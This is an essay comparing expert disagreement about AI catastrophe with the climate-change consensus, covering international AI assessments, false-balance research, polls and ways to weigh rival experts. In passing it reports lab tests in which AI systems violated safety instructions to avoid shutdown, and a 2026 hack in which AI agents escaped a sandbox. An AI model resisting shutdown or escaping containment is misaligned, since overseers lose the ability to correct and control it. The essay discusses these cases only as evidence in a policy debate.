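Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, with contributions from more than 100 experts, appeared on 3 February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of an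 advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore have some input but do not approve the text line by line. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one. China and Britain backed both.

The 2025 edition described three views on whether people will lose control of AI in the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. The 2026 edition again reported widely varying views, but its contributors agreed that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Inside Privacy adds that those systems may show early signs of the relevant behaviour.

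The report describes the range of expert views honestly, but it doesn't estimate how many experts hold each one, which even a flawed survey can do. A sceptic might also object that its chairman, Bengio, is among the best-known people warning about AI. The wording on loss of control is some reassurance, because it gives the view he rejects the same standing as his own.

A finding about current systems also goes out of date quickly. Axios repeated this one as a statement about "today's systems" in September 2026, seven months after it was published. By then, the Hugging Face hack had happened. The finding may still have been true, since a break-in that people can stop is not a permanent loss of control, but it was not based on an examination of the agents involved.

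### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Minkara says it has 40 members, whose terms run from February 2026 to February 2029. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans still sit on the panel because members serve as individuals. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa.

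The panel can assess evidence and publish reports, but it has no regulatory role. Its mandate excludes military AI, which is a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophe. The panel's first findings appeared in July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It also plans shorter briefs on particular topics and a first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

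Members described the preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. They affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". They wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as the systems gain autonomy, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. They cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

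They gave no probability for such an outcome and did not describe the split among experts over how likely it is, although their mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They also left loss of control off their list of areas where they can't yet draw confident conclusions, which includes jobs, productivity and biological weapons. The list gives only examples, but the omission is surprising.

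The panel handled economics much better. It reported forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also identified the main source of disagreement, so readers know what to watch for. In one large survey, experts differed mostly over how the economy would absorb AI, and much less over how fast AI would advance. The panel could treat loss of control the same way in 2027.

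At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the science is here" and that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). That is fair for documented harms such as sexual deepfakes, but he claimed more than the panel did about loss of control.

The two AI assessments share a chairman, and the United Nations panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its points about risk. The two assessments therefore don't independently confirm each other.

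### An agreed finding or a map of disagreement

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role | Nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
| How authors express certainty | Two defined scales | Ordinary prose | Ordinary prose |
| Time between main reports | Eight years between the last two on physical science | About a year | A year (planned) |
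| Main statement on the danger | Human influence on warming is unequivocal. | Systems in early 2026 could not cause a loss of control, and experts disagree about later ones. | The risk of losing control grows with autonomy. |

The IPCC can report an agreed finding about the cause of warming because the research supports one. A panel on AI that announced a similar finding about catastrophe, in either direction, would misreport its field. Under the IPCC's rules, the claim that people will lose control of AI would probably be rated "limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level or probability. This rating would be more informative than "may" or "could", which readers can interpret as they like.

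The same rules would allow firmer statements about narrower claims. The evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions is already much better than the evidence about what far more capable agents would do. An assessment that rated each claim separately could report agreement on the first and disagreement on the second, but a single paragraph on "loss of control" makes that difference hard to see. Researchers can also agree on what to investigate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes assessing the risk of losing control among its priorities, and researchers can support that work even if they think the risk is tiny.

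### Can an assessment create agreement?

Climate scientists mostly reached agreement through research, and the IPCC recorded it afterwards. McSweeney notes that the IPCC's narrower 2021 range for climate sensitivity broadly followed a major 2020 study. The range did not come from bargaining among delegates.

The IPCC creates agreement among governments about what scientists have found. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins, who helped write the 2021 report, stressed to reporters that every government had accepted the word "unequivocal". But at a session in October 2025, governments could not agree on a timetable for the next assessment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Many wanted the main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to examine drafts. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented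 in IPCC history* describes how the dispute continued.

Line-by-line approval would therefore do little at present to reduce disagreement among AI researchers. Delegates could probably write a sentence about loss of control that both Bengio and Yann LeCun would accept, but only by making it vague.

An assessment could still help AI researchers reach agreement by changing the evidence available to them. The UN panel notes that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Climate scientists on every side could examine the same temperature records long before they agreed on what the records meant. If the panel persuaded governments to require independent tests and publish the results, Bengio and LeCun could at least base their arguments on the same data.

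## How disagreement reaches the public and what it does to belief

Few people read IPCC reports or surveys of AI researchers. Most learn what experts think from the news, where reporters decide whom to quote and at what length. Those choices can make a nearly unanimous field look divided. Psychologists have tested how much such impressions change what people believe and which policies they support.

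### Balance in climate news

A reporter who can't judge a technical dispute will often quote both sides. This is usually fair on a question of values, but on a question that specialists have settled it produces false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same weight as the consensus and experts seem evenly split.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how common this was in four leading American newspapers, the *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*. They drew a random sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories, excluding opinion pieces and letters, that mentioned "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

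| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave human and purely natural causes roughly equal attention | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt about it | 6% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 6% |

Some of the balanced articles were probably fair when they appeared. Boykoff and Boykoff found a significant gap between newspaper coverage and the scientific consensus in every year from 1990, but the IPCC did not report a "discernible" human influence until 1995. A reporter who gave natural causes equal space in 1990 may have described the science of that year reasonably well, though the same article would have been misleading by 2002.

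The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's study confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The study also coded how newspapers covered policy, treating "mandatory and immediate action" as the scientific position. But a reporter can quote supporters and opponents of a carbon tax without misreporting the science.

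An earlier post on the same blog, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), disputes that the coverage misled the public at all, because polls had repeatedly found that Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. But people can accept this without knowing how many scientists do. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2014 national survey in which only 12% of Americans put scientific agreement at 90% or higher.

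Newspapers have since largely given up false balance on the cause of warming. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up study in which American papers diverged from the consensus in 2003 and 2004 but less so in 2005 and 2006, while British papers showed no significant divergence in any of those years. McAllister and her colleagues coded articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Of the 2,662 articles that discussed the cause of warming, 90% reflected the consensus, 6% were falsely balanced and 4% denied or played down the human role. The share of accurate articles was lowest in 2010, at 82%, just after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia.

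The 90% accuracy figure may be slightly too high. The coders counted an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted, as in a report on a senator's plans for an emissions bill. They also included letters and editorials, which the 2004 study had left out. Still, differences in method probably can't explain a fall in balanced articles from 53% to 6%.

Accuracy also varied widely around this average. About 71% of the relevant articles in Canada's *National Post* were accurate, with similar figures for Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, compared with 95% in the *Guardian* and 97% in the *Toronto Star*. Readers who relied on one of the first three papers would have found a balanced or contrarian account in more than a quarter of these articles.

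Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of climate reporting, thinks the correction has gone too far. In *Climate journalism is broken*, he complains that the "balance as bias" argument has driven certain voices out of the established press, so that climate stories now typically include no differences of opinion. The newspaper counts don't disprove this, because they cover only the cause of warming. He has a point where climate experts disagree. They disagree, for example, about how much damage 3 °C of warming would do, so an article that quotes only one economist on that question leaves readers unaware of the dispute.

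### What two quotations do

Editors at the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have tried to solve the problem with weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter quotes both sides but also says where most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works under ideal conditions, in which readers see the exact numbers.

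Koehler showed each of 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, along with how a real panel of leading economists had responded to it. Two of the statements had near-unanimous support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also saw one short comment from an economist on each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments.

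The comments made little difference on the divided issues. On the near-unanimous ones, people who read the two comments saw much less agreement among the experts, even though the true percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated each film's overall score. When they also read one glowing and one hostile excerpt, their estimates differed less between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but rose to 0.59 when participants had to rate each excerpt first. Newspaper readers probably pay more attention to a vivid quotation than to a percentage, so the distortion outside the laboratory may be nearer the larger figure.

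Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not take into account that someone picked the dissenter because dissenters are rare. Or two opposing comments may lead people to imagine two camps, which moves their estimate of expert opinion towards an even split. Quoting experts in proportion to their numbers might help, but with 97% agreement a reporter would need about 32 quotations from the majority for each one from a dissenter.

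Neither experiment dealt with a subject on which most participants had firm opinions, as many people do about climate change. Both mainly measured what readers thought the experts believed. Earlier evidence on climate was mixed. Koehler cites a 2004 experiment in which adding a dissenting scientist to a newspaper article on global warming had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers. More recently, researchers at Northwestern University tested false balance on climate change directly. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, and that a statement stressing the broad agreement of experts reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers. This is compatible with Koehler's result if such a statement shrinks the distortion without removing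 it.

### Accurate balance on AI

AI researchers are divided on the chance of catastrophe, so a reporter who quotes one worried and one unworried researcher is not creating false balance. Koehler's results suggest that this pairing would do little to distort readers' sense of how much experts agree, though it could still mislead them about what the experts think.

If a reporter quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, readers will picture two hostile camps, each certain of its position. Yet the median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and only one in ten gave it 25% or more. Few of them hold a view close to Yampolskiy's, and many would reject LeCun's. It would be more accurate to write that most AI researchers think a catastrophe unlikely, but more than a third put the chance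 at 10% or higher.

What counts as balance also depends on the claim. Since the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, a reporter who found someone to deny that AI agents can break out of a sandbox would be creating false balance. But experts still dispute whether much more capable systems would seek power, so a story that quotes only one side misleads readers. Quoting only the company leaders who backed a slowdown in September 2026 wrongly suggests that the field agrees, and quoting only LeCun and Andrew Ng does the same in the other direction.

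Measuring the quality of AI coverage would therefore require a different method from Boykoff and Boykoff's, which compares every article with one agreed scientific position. Coders would first have to identify the claim at issue, then compare the range of views in the article with the range among experts. They would also have to decide whose range to use. Superforecasters give much lower estimates of the risk than people who work on existential risk, so the same article could look alarmist against one group's estimates and complacent against the other's.

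### The gateway belief model

If people underestimate how many climate scientists agree, correcting them might also change their minds about the climate. The gateway belief model is the hypothesis that learning of expert agreement changes a person's own beliefs, which then change worry and support for action. It has three steps:

1. A message about expert agreement raises the reader's estimate of how many scientists agree.
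2. The higher estimate strengthens the reader's own belief that the planet is warming and that humans are the cause. It also increases worry, both directly and through those beliefs.
3. Stronger beliefs and greater worry increase support for public action.

Van der Linden and his co-authors tested the model in 2015 on 1,104 Americans. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a survey. In between, all but a control group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, presented in one of several forms, such as a sentence or a pie chart.

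At the start, participants guessed on average that 67% of scientists agreed. The message raised their estimates by 12.8 points compared with the control group. The researchers then calculated how strongly a change in one answer went with a change in the next. Each extra point of perceived agreement, for example, went with a 0.15-point increase in belief that humans cause climate change. Multiplying these figures along the chain gives the effect the model implies for each outcome.

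| Outcome | Calculation | Implied effect of the message, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | Measured directly | 12.8 |
| Belief that the planet is warming | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.54 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Worry | (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) | 1.25 |
| Support for public action | (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) | 0.51 |

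The message therefore changed people's estimates of expert agreement substantially, but the implied rise in support for action was only about half a point. Dan Kahan, the Yale researcher on risk perception, questioned in 2015 whether an effect on support would matter in practice, and the small size of the rise supports his doubt. Support averaged 75 before anyone read the message, so it had less room to rise than other answers, but it could still have risen by far more than half a point.

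The later steps have a second weakness. The researchers chose at random who saw the message, but not how far each reader's estimate moved. Someone who became more favourable toward climate science in general during the survey might have raised every answer together. The experiment is strong evidence for the first step, but weaker evidence that perceived agreement causes the rest. This difference mattered for vaccines. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination*, published in 2024, reports that people who perceived more agreement among scientists also supported vaccination more, but that experiments found no evidence that telling people about the agreement increased their support.

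### How large are the effects?

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans. They hid its purpose by adding questions about the Apple Watch, drunk-driving laws and a new *Star Wars* film. The results again fitted the chain, and this time the message also had a direct effect on support for public action. Two other teams whose work they review had found no direct effect on support for climate policy. Van der Linden and his co-authors reply that a message can work indirectly through beliefs even when no total effect is detectable. That is statistically correct, but a campaigner who wants more support for a policy needs a total effect.

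The broadest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), covered 10,527 people in 27 countries. It compared people who read the 97% message with people who read an unrelated one. It reports effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column below gives the share of the control group that would score lower than the average person who read the message, if answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, it would be 50%.

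| Outcome | *d* | Control group below the average message reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

As in the 2015 calculation, the effect is large on what people think scientists believe, small on what they believe themselves, and close to zero on what they want done. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action.

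The participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited a convenience sample online, and 68% had a university degree. On average, participants already put scientific agreement at about 85%, only 12 points too low, which left less to correct. Those who started with lower estimates changed them more, and their belief in climate change also rose more. There was weak evidence that their support for action did not rise more.

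Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis. It did no better than the short one. Participants had guessed that figure almost correctly beforehand, so they learned little from it. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, since readers can infer that about one expert in eight does not share the view.

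Earlier experiments had similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Većkalov and colleagues put the pooled effect on perceived agreement about climate at 0.56. Across this and another meta-analysis, they put the effects on personal beliefs and worry at 0.09 to 0.12. The other meta-analysis covered many kinds of messages, including those about consensus, and found no effect on support for public action.

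All of these studies measured the effect of one brief message, and van der Linden's team argues that a real campaign would repeat it many times through different messengers. Repetition might build up the small effects, but each repeat might also have less effect, because Većkalov and colleagues found that the message worked less well on people who already knew it.

### Choosing experts by their values

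Kahan offered a rival account in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, a 2011 paper with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman. They described a fictional scientist with excellent credentials to participants and asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. His credentials stayed the same, but his position on a disputed risk, such as climate change, varied. Participants were more willing to accept him as an expert when his position suited their values. People who value free enterprise and hierarchy tended to trust him when he played down the danger of climate change, and people with egalitarian values tended to trust him when he stressed it.

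On this account, both groups respect scientific opinion but count different people as scientists. Telling a conservative that 97% of experts agree might then achieve nothing or even backfire, because the 97% includes people the conservative does not regard as experts.

The gateway experiments have not shown a backfire effect. In 2015 Republicans raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats did, and in 2019 conservatives and people who doubted climate change raised theirs more than others did. In the 27-country test, the message also worked somewhat better on right-leaning people and on those with little trust in climate scientists. These groups had more room to move towards the correct figure because they started with lower estimates.

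Kahan's experiment and the gateway experiments may have produced different results because they put people in different situations. A percentage alone gives readers no individual scientist to distrust, whereas newspapers and television present particular scientists, often alongside someone who disagrees. The Cultural Cognition Project questions whether laboratory effects would last when people encounter competing messages and want to defend their side. Van der Linden and colleagues themselves note that a consensus message is less persuasive when someone contests it.

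Kahan also points out that public understanding of the consensus barely changed during a decade of efforts to communicate it. Defenders of the gateway model answer that past campaigns reached too few people while misinformation spread. They may be right, but then the message's effect depends on how many people it reaches and how much misinformation they also see. Landrum and Slater, who reviewed the dispute, list objections to the model's statistics as well as studies that failed to reproduce its results.

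People have even more freedom to choose their experts on AI risk than on climate change. Someone who rejects the consensus on climate change has to discount nearly every specialist in the field, while someone who finds the danger from AI implausible can prefer Yann LeCun to Geoffrey Hinton. Their credentials don't settle the matter, because both have won the Turing Award.

### What a little dissent does

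Political strategists understood that apparent disagreement among scientists could sway public opinion before psychologists tested the effect. In a 2002 memo quoted by van der Linden and colleagues, the Republican adviser Frank Luntz warned that public views on global warming would change if people came to think the science was settled. He advised his clients to keep "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate".

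In a survey experiment published in 2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered Americans' support for environmental policy. A later set of experiments, *The gateway (mis)belief model*, tested the gateway model in reverse by exposing people to misinformation that cast doubt on the climate consensus. The misinformation lowered their estimates of scientific agreement and weakened later links in the model's chain, though not every link was statistically significant. Sander van der Linden told PsyPost that it is harder to predict which beliefs or emotions will change in response to misinformation than to accurate information, but that misinformation ultimately undermines support for action. He added that the samples did not represent the general population.

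Together with Koehler's results, these experiments suggest that contrarians can succeed just by making readers think that scientists are still arguing, even if they persuade no one that the planet is not warming. The experiments don't show that dissent is more powerful than consensus. They used different messages and asked about different policies, so their effects on support can't be compared directly.

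The public hears warnings of AI catastrophe alongside open disagreement among the best-known researchers. If modest dissent weakens support for environmental rules, one would expect this disagreement to make people reluctant to restrain AI.

### One evening at Harvard

Researchers have applied the gateway model to AI's benefits. Two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI meant to serve the public good. The experiments don't show how people would respond to expert agreement or disagreement about catastrophe. An experimenter could test this using two accurate summaries of the 2023 survey. One group would be told that more than a third of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, and another that most give it less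 than a one-in-ten chance. The experimenter would then compare the groups' support for restrictions.

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. For a study of how people responded to the warning in person, 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered the same survey before and after the event.

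The audience was already alarmed before the event, with a median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 40–60% range. Afterward, the median was in the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and is a better guide, because a median taken from broad ranges can jump when only a few people change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change theirs. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to change their answers.

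| How much they had heard about AI risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before. The experts' fall comes from two people, so it may well be chance. But one would expect the effect to shrink like this if informed people had already heard the arguments. This pattern also fits the adversarial collaboration described earlier, in which eight weeks of study barely moved people who already had strong views.

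*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is weak evidence about the public, however. People chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice or from social pressure, although the survey was anonymous. The organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known. Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, wrote the study, and they acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure.

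Among the event's audience, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. For comparison, the study cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The gap between the audience and the undergraduates shows that such an audience is a poor guide to opinion even at its own university.

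### What Americans want without a consensus

National polls are better evidence, and in 2026 they consistently found that most Americans want AI to move more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five of them.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
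| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet their totals differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Quinnipiac's question mentioned "powerful" systems, gave safety as the reason for waiting, and implied that the delay would be temporary. CBS asked only what companies should do about the speed of research and development. With no condition attached, only 12% of CBS respondents chose to stop development and 43% chose to slow it down, whereas 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents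 chose to stop until safety could be evaluated.

AI researchers were much more evenly divided than the public in the AI Impacts survey, where about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic and 38% said faster progress would. They answered in late 2023, before the incidents of 2026, so the gap between researchers and the public may be narrower now. Even so, the polls show that a majority can favour caution without an expert consensus, which suggests that visible disagreement among experts is not enough to keep the public from wanting restraint.

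Perceived agreement may still matter. None of the five questions mentions experts, and many respondents may believe that AI researchers agree with each other more than they do, especially after the heads of several companies called for a slowdown in September. But this is less likely to be the whole explanation, because 59% of respondents in the Fox News poll already thought AI was moving too quickly eight months earlier.

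People may also want slower AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten Americans consider protecting workers an important priority for the government's approach to AI, and about as many say the same of keeping AI under human control. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they are also concerned about jobs. Someone who fears being replaced at work could still want slower AI even if economists and AI safety researchers disagreed completely about extinction.

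The Americans in the 2015 gateway experiment on climate change scored 75 out of 100 on support for public action before they read any message, though they guessed that only two-thirds of scientists agreed. General support for action didn't depend on perceived unanimity there either. The five AI questions don't mention any downside of action. A harder test for both subjects would include one, such as a carbon tax or the loss of medical advances that faster AI might bring.

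Majority opinion has not decided policy either. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hendrix notes a *Washington Post* report that Democrats attacked Trump's position in the midterm elections. The gap between the parties was 10 points in the January poll and 22 to 27 points in the three autumn polls that published one. The questions differ, so this is only a hint that opinion on AI is becoming more partisan. If it is, Kahan's experiment suggests that Democrats and Republicans may come to disagree about which AI researchers are experts.

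## How to weigh and act on a warning that experts dispute

People who trust only the experts whose conclusions suit them are unlikely to find out when they are wrong. But outsiders struggle to choose experts better, because judging who is right seems to require knowledge they lack. Governments have the same difficulty and often have to act before the dispute is settled.

### Five tests for rival experts

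The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a novice could have good reason to trust one of two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. The number of other experts who agree with each.
3. Other qualified people's opinion of each expert, including formal credentials.
4. Interests and biases that could distort each expert's view.
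5. Each expert's record on earlier questions.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a polished debater can fake such knowledge. An expert's interests are often easier to discover. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

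Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse over a given city in a given year, but when the day comes, anyone there can see whether the specialist was right.

| Test | Humans are the main cause of recent warming | AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Specialists answered the Department of Energy's 2025 report claim by claim, and readers can check the disputed citations. | Both sides have replies to the other's main points. |
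| Numbers | 98.7% of confirmed climate experts agree. | Individual estimates run from near zero to 99%. |
| Credentials | About 80% of researchers who signed contrarian statements had published fewer than 20 climate papers. | Turing Award winners disagree with each other. |
| Interests | Some dissenters have ties to industry, and climate researchers depend on grants. | Company shares, rival start-ups and research funding affect both sides. |
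| Track record | Most relevant papers from 1965 to 1979 pointed to warming, and the planet has warmed. | Some people have forecast AI progress well, but nobody has a record on catastrophes. |

On the cause of warming, most of the tests favour the consensus. The test of interests is the least clear of the five, but economic geologists, who often work for companies that extract fuels, mostly accept the consensus too. On AI, none of the tests settles the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both backed neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, when most of their colleagues had given up on it. That record is a good reason to listen to them about which methods will work, but a much weaker reason to trust them about what the resulting machines will do to society, which the two men disagree about.

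*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, questioning whether novices who make such comparisons will reliably reach better-justified judgments. That pessimism seems right for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because an outsider who applies all five tests honestly will still have a wide range of possible answers.

### A hundred copies of one opinion

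Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because some of them may be repeating others. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Using Bayes' rule for updating a belief on new evidence, Goldman proves that the followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert who is right 80% of the time then endorses it. The expert would endorse a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so the endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The novice should now give the claim odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

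When a second person agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, this time by

When a second person agrees with the first about a disputed claim, the strength of the evidence their agreement adds is the chance that they would agree if the claim is true, divided by the chance that they would agree if it is false. If the ratio is close to 1, the agreement adds little evidence, because the second person would have been about as likely to agree either way.

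Someone who copies an expert always agrees, whether or not the warning is true, so their agreement does not change the odds that it is true. The same holds for someone who repeats the expert only 40% of the time, if they are equally likely to do so whether the warning is true or false, because 0.4 ÷ 0.4 is 1. Agreement from an equally accurate expert who investigates separately multiplies the odds by 4.

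| Who endorses the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| That expert and 100 copyists | 4 × 1¹⁰⁰ = 4 to 1 | 80% |
| That expert, 99 copyists and one independent expert | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Five independent experts | 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

Five people who checked a claim for themselves are much better evidence than 101 people, most of whom did not. Many of the Earth scientists in climate polls have never studied attribution and presumably rely on colleagues who have, so the polls contain fewer independent judgments than respondents. In the AI debate, people who attend the same meetings and read the same books may give similar estimates for that reason alone. Sceptics who have simply adopted LeCun's view don't add an independent judgment either. The estimates of about 10% from language models may be an especially clear case of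 copied opinion.

Miller finds Goldman's emphasis on independent individuals unsatisfactory. Scientists divide up their work, rely on one another's results and criticise each other's reasoning before they agree. This makes their opinions less independent but usually makes their shared conclusion more trustworthy. Miller therefore asks whether there are different lines of evidence as well as different people. A biologist who accepts the attribution studies without checking them adds little support, but the cooling stratosphere is a separate reason to believe that greenhouse gases are responsible for the warming.

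### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller's three conditions for trusting a consensus, introduced earlier, are that the experts share terms and standards of evidence, that separate lines of evidence seem to converge, and that the experts are socially diverse. Each is a matter of degree. Together they are meant to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front.

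Expert consensus can be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were to blame, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling patented antacids. These separate influences all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria and then cured his infection with antibiotics.

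Experts may also agree in public while disagreeing in private. In 1956 geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses of atomic radiation in a joint report for the US National Academy of Sciences. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they believed the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller defends the diversity condition with an imaginary case. Suppose several kinds of study all suggest that passive smoking is harmless, and an outsider learns that tobacco companies helped fund all of them. The evidence still seems to converge, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

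The consensus on the cause of warming meets all three conditions fairly well. The evidence converges, as described earlier, and researchers share the same physics and temperature records. Those who accept the conclusion include academics in many countries and geologists with commercial reasons to doubt it. Even the small amount of dissent is mildly reassuring, because it shows that scientists can disagree in public.

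Experts have no consensus on AI catastrophe, but the conditions for trusting a consensus can also help judge the agreement within each camp. Agreement among the leaders polled at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security is weak on diversity and shared terms, because most came from one movement and they understood "disempowerment" differently. Superforecasters who give very low estimates often start from the same observation, that extinctions are rare, so their agreement does not rest on many separate lines of evidence.

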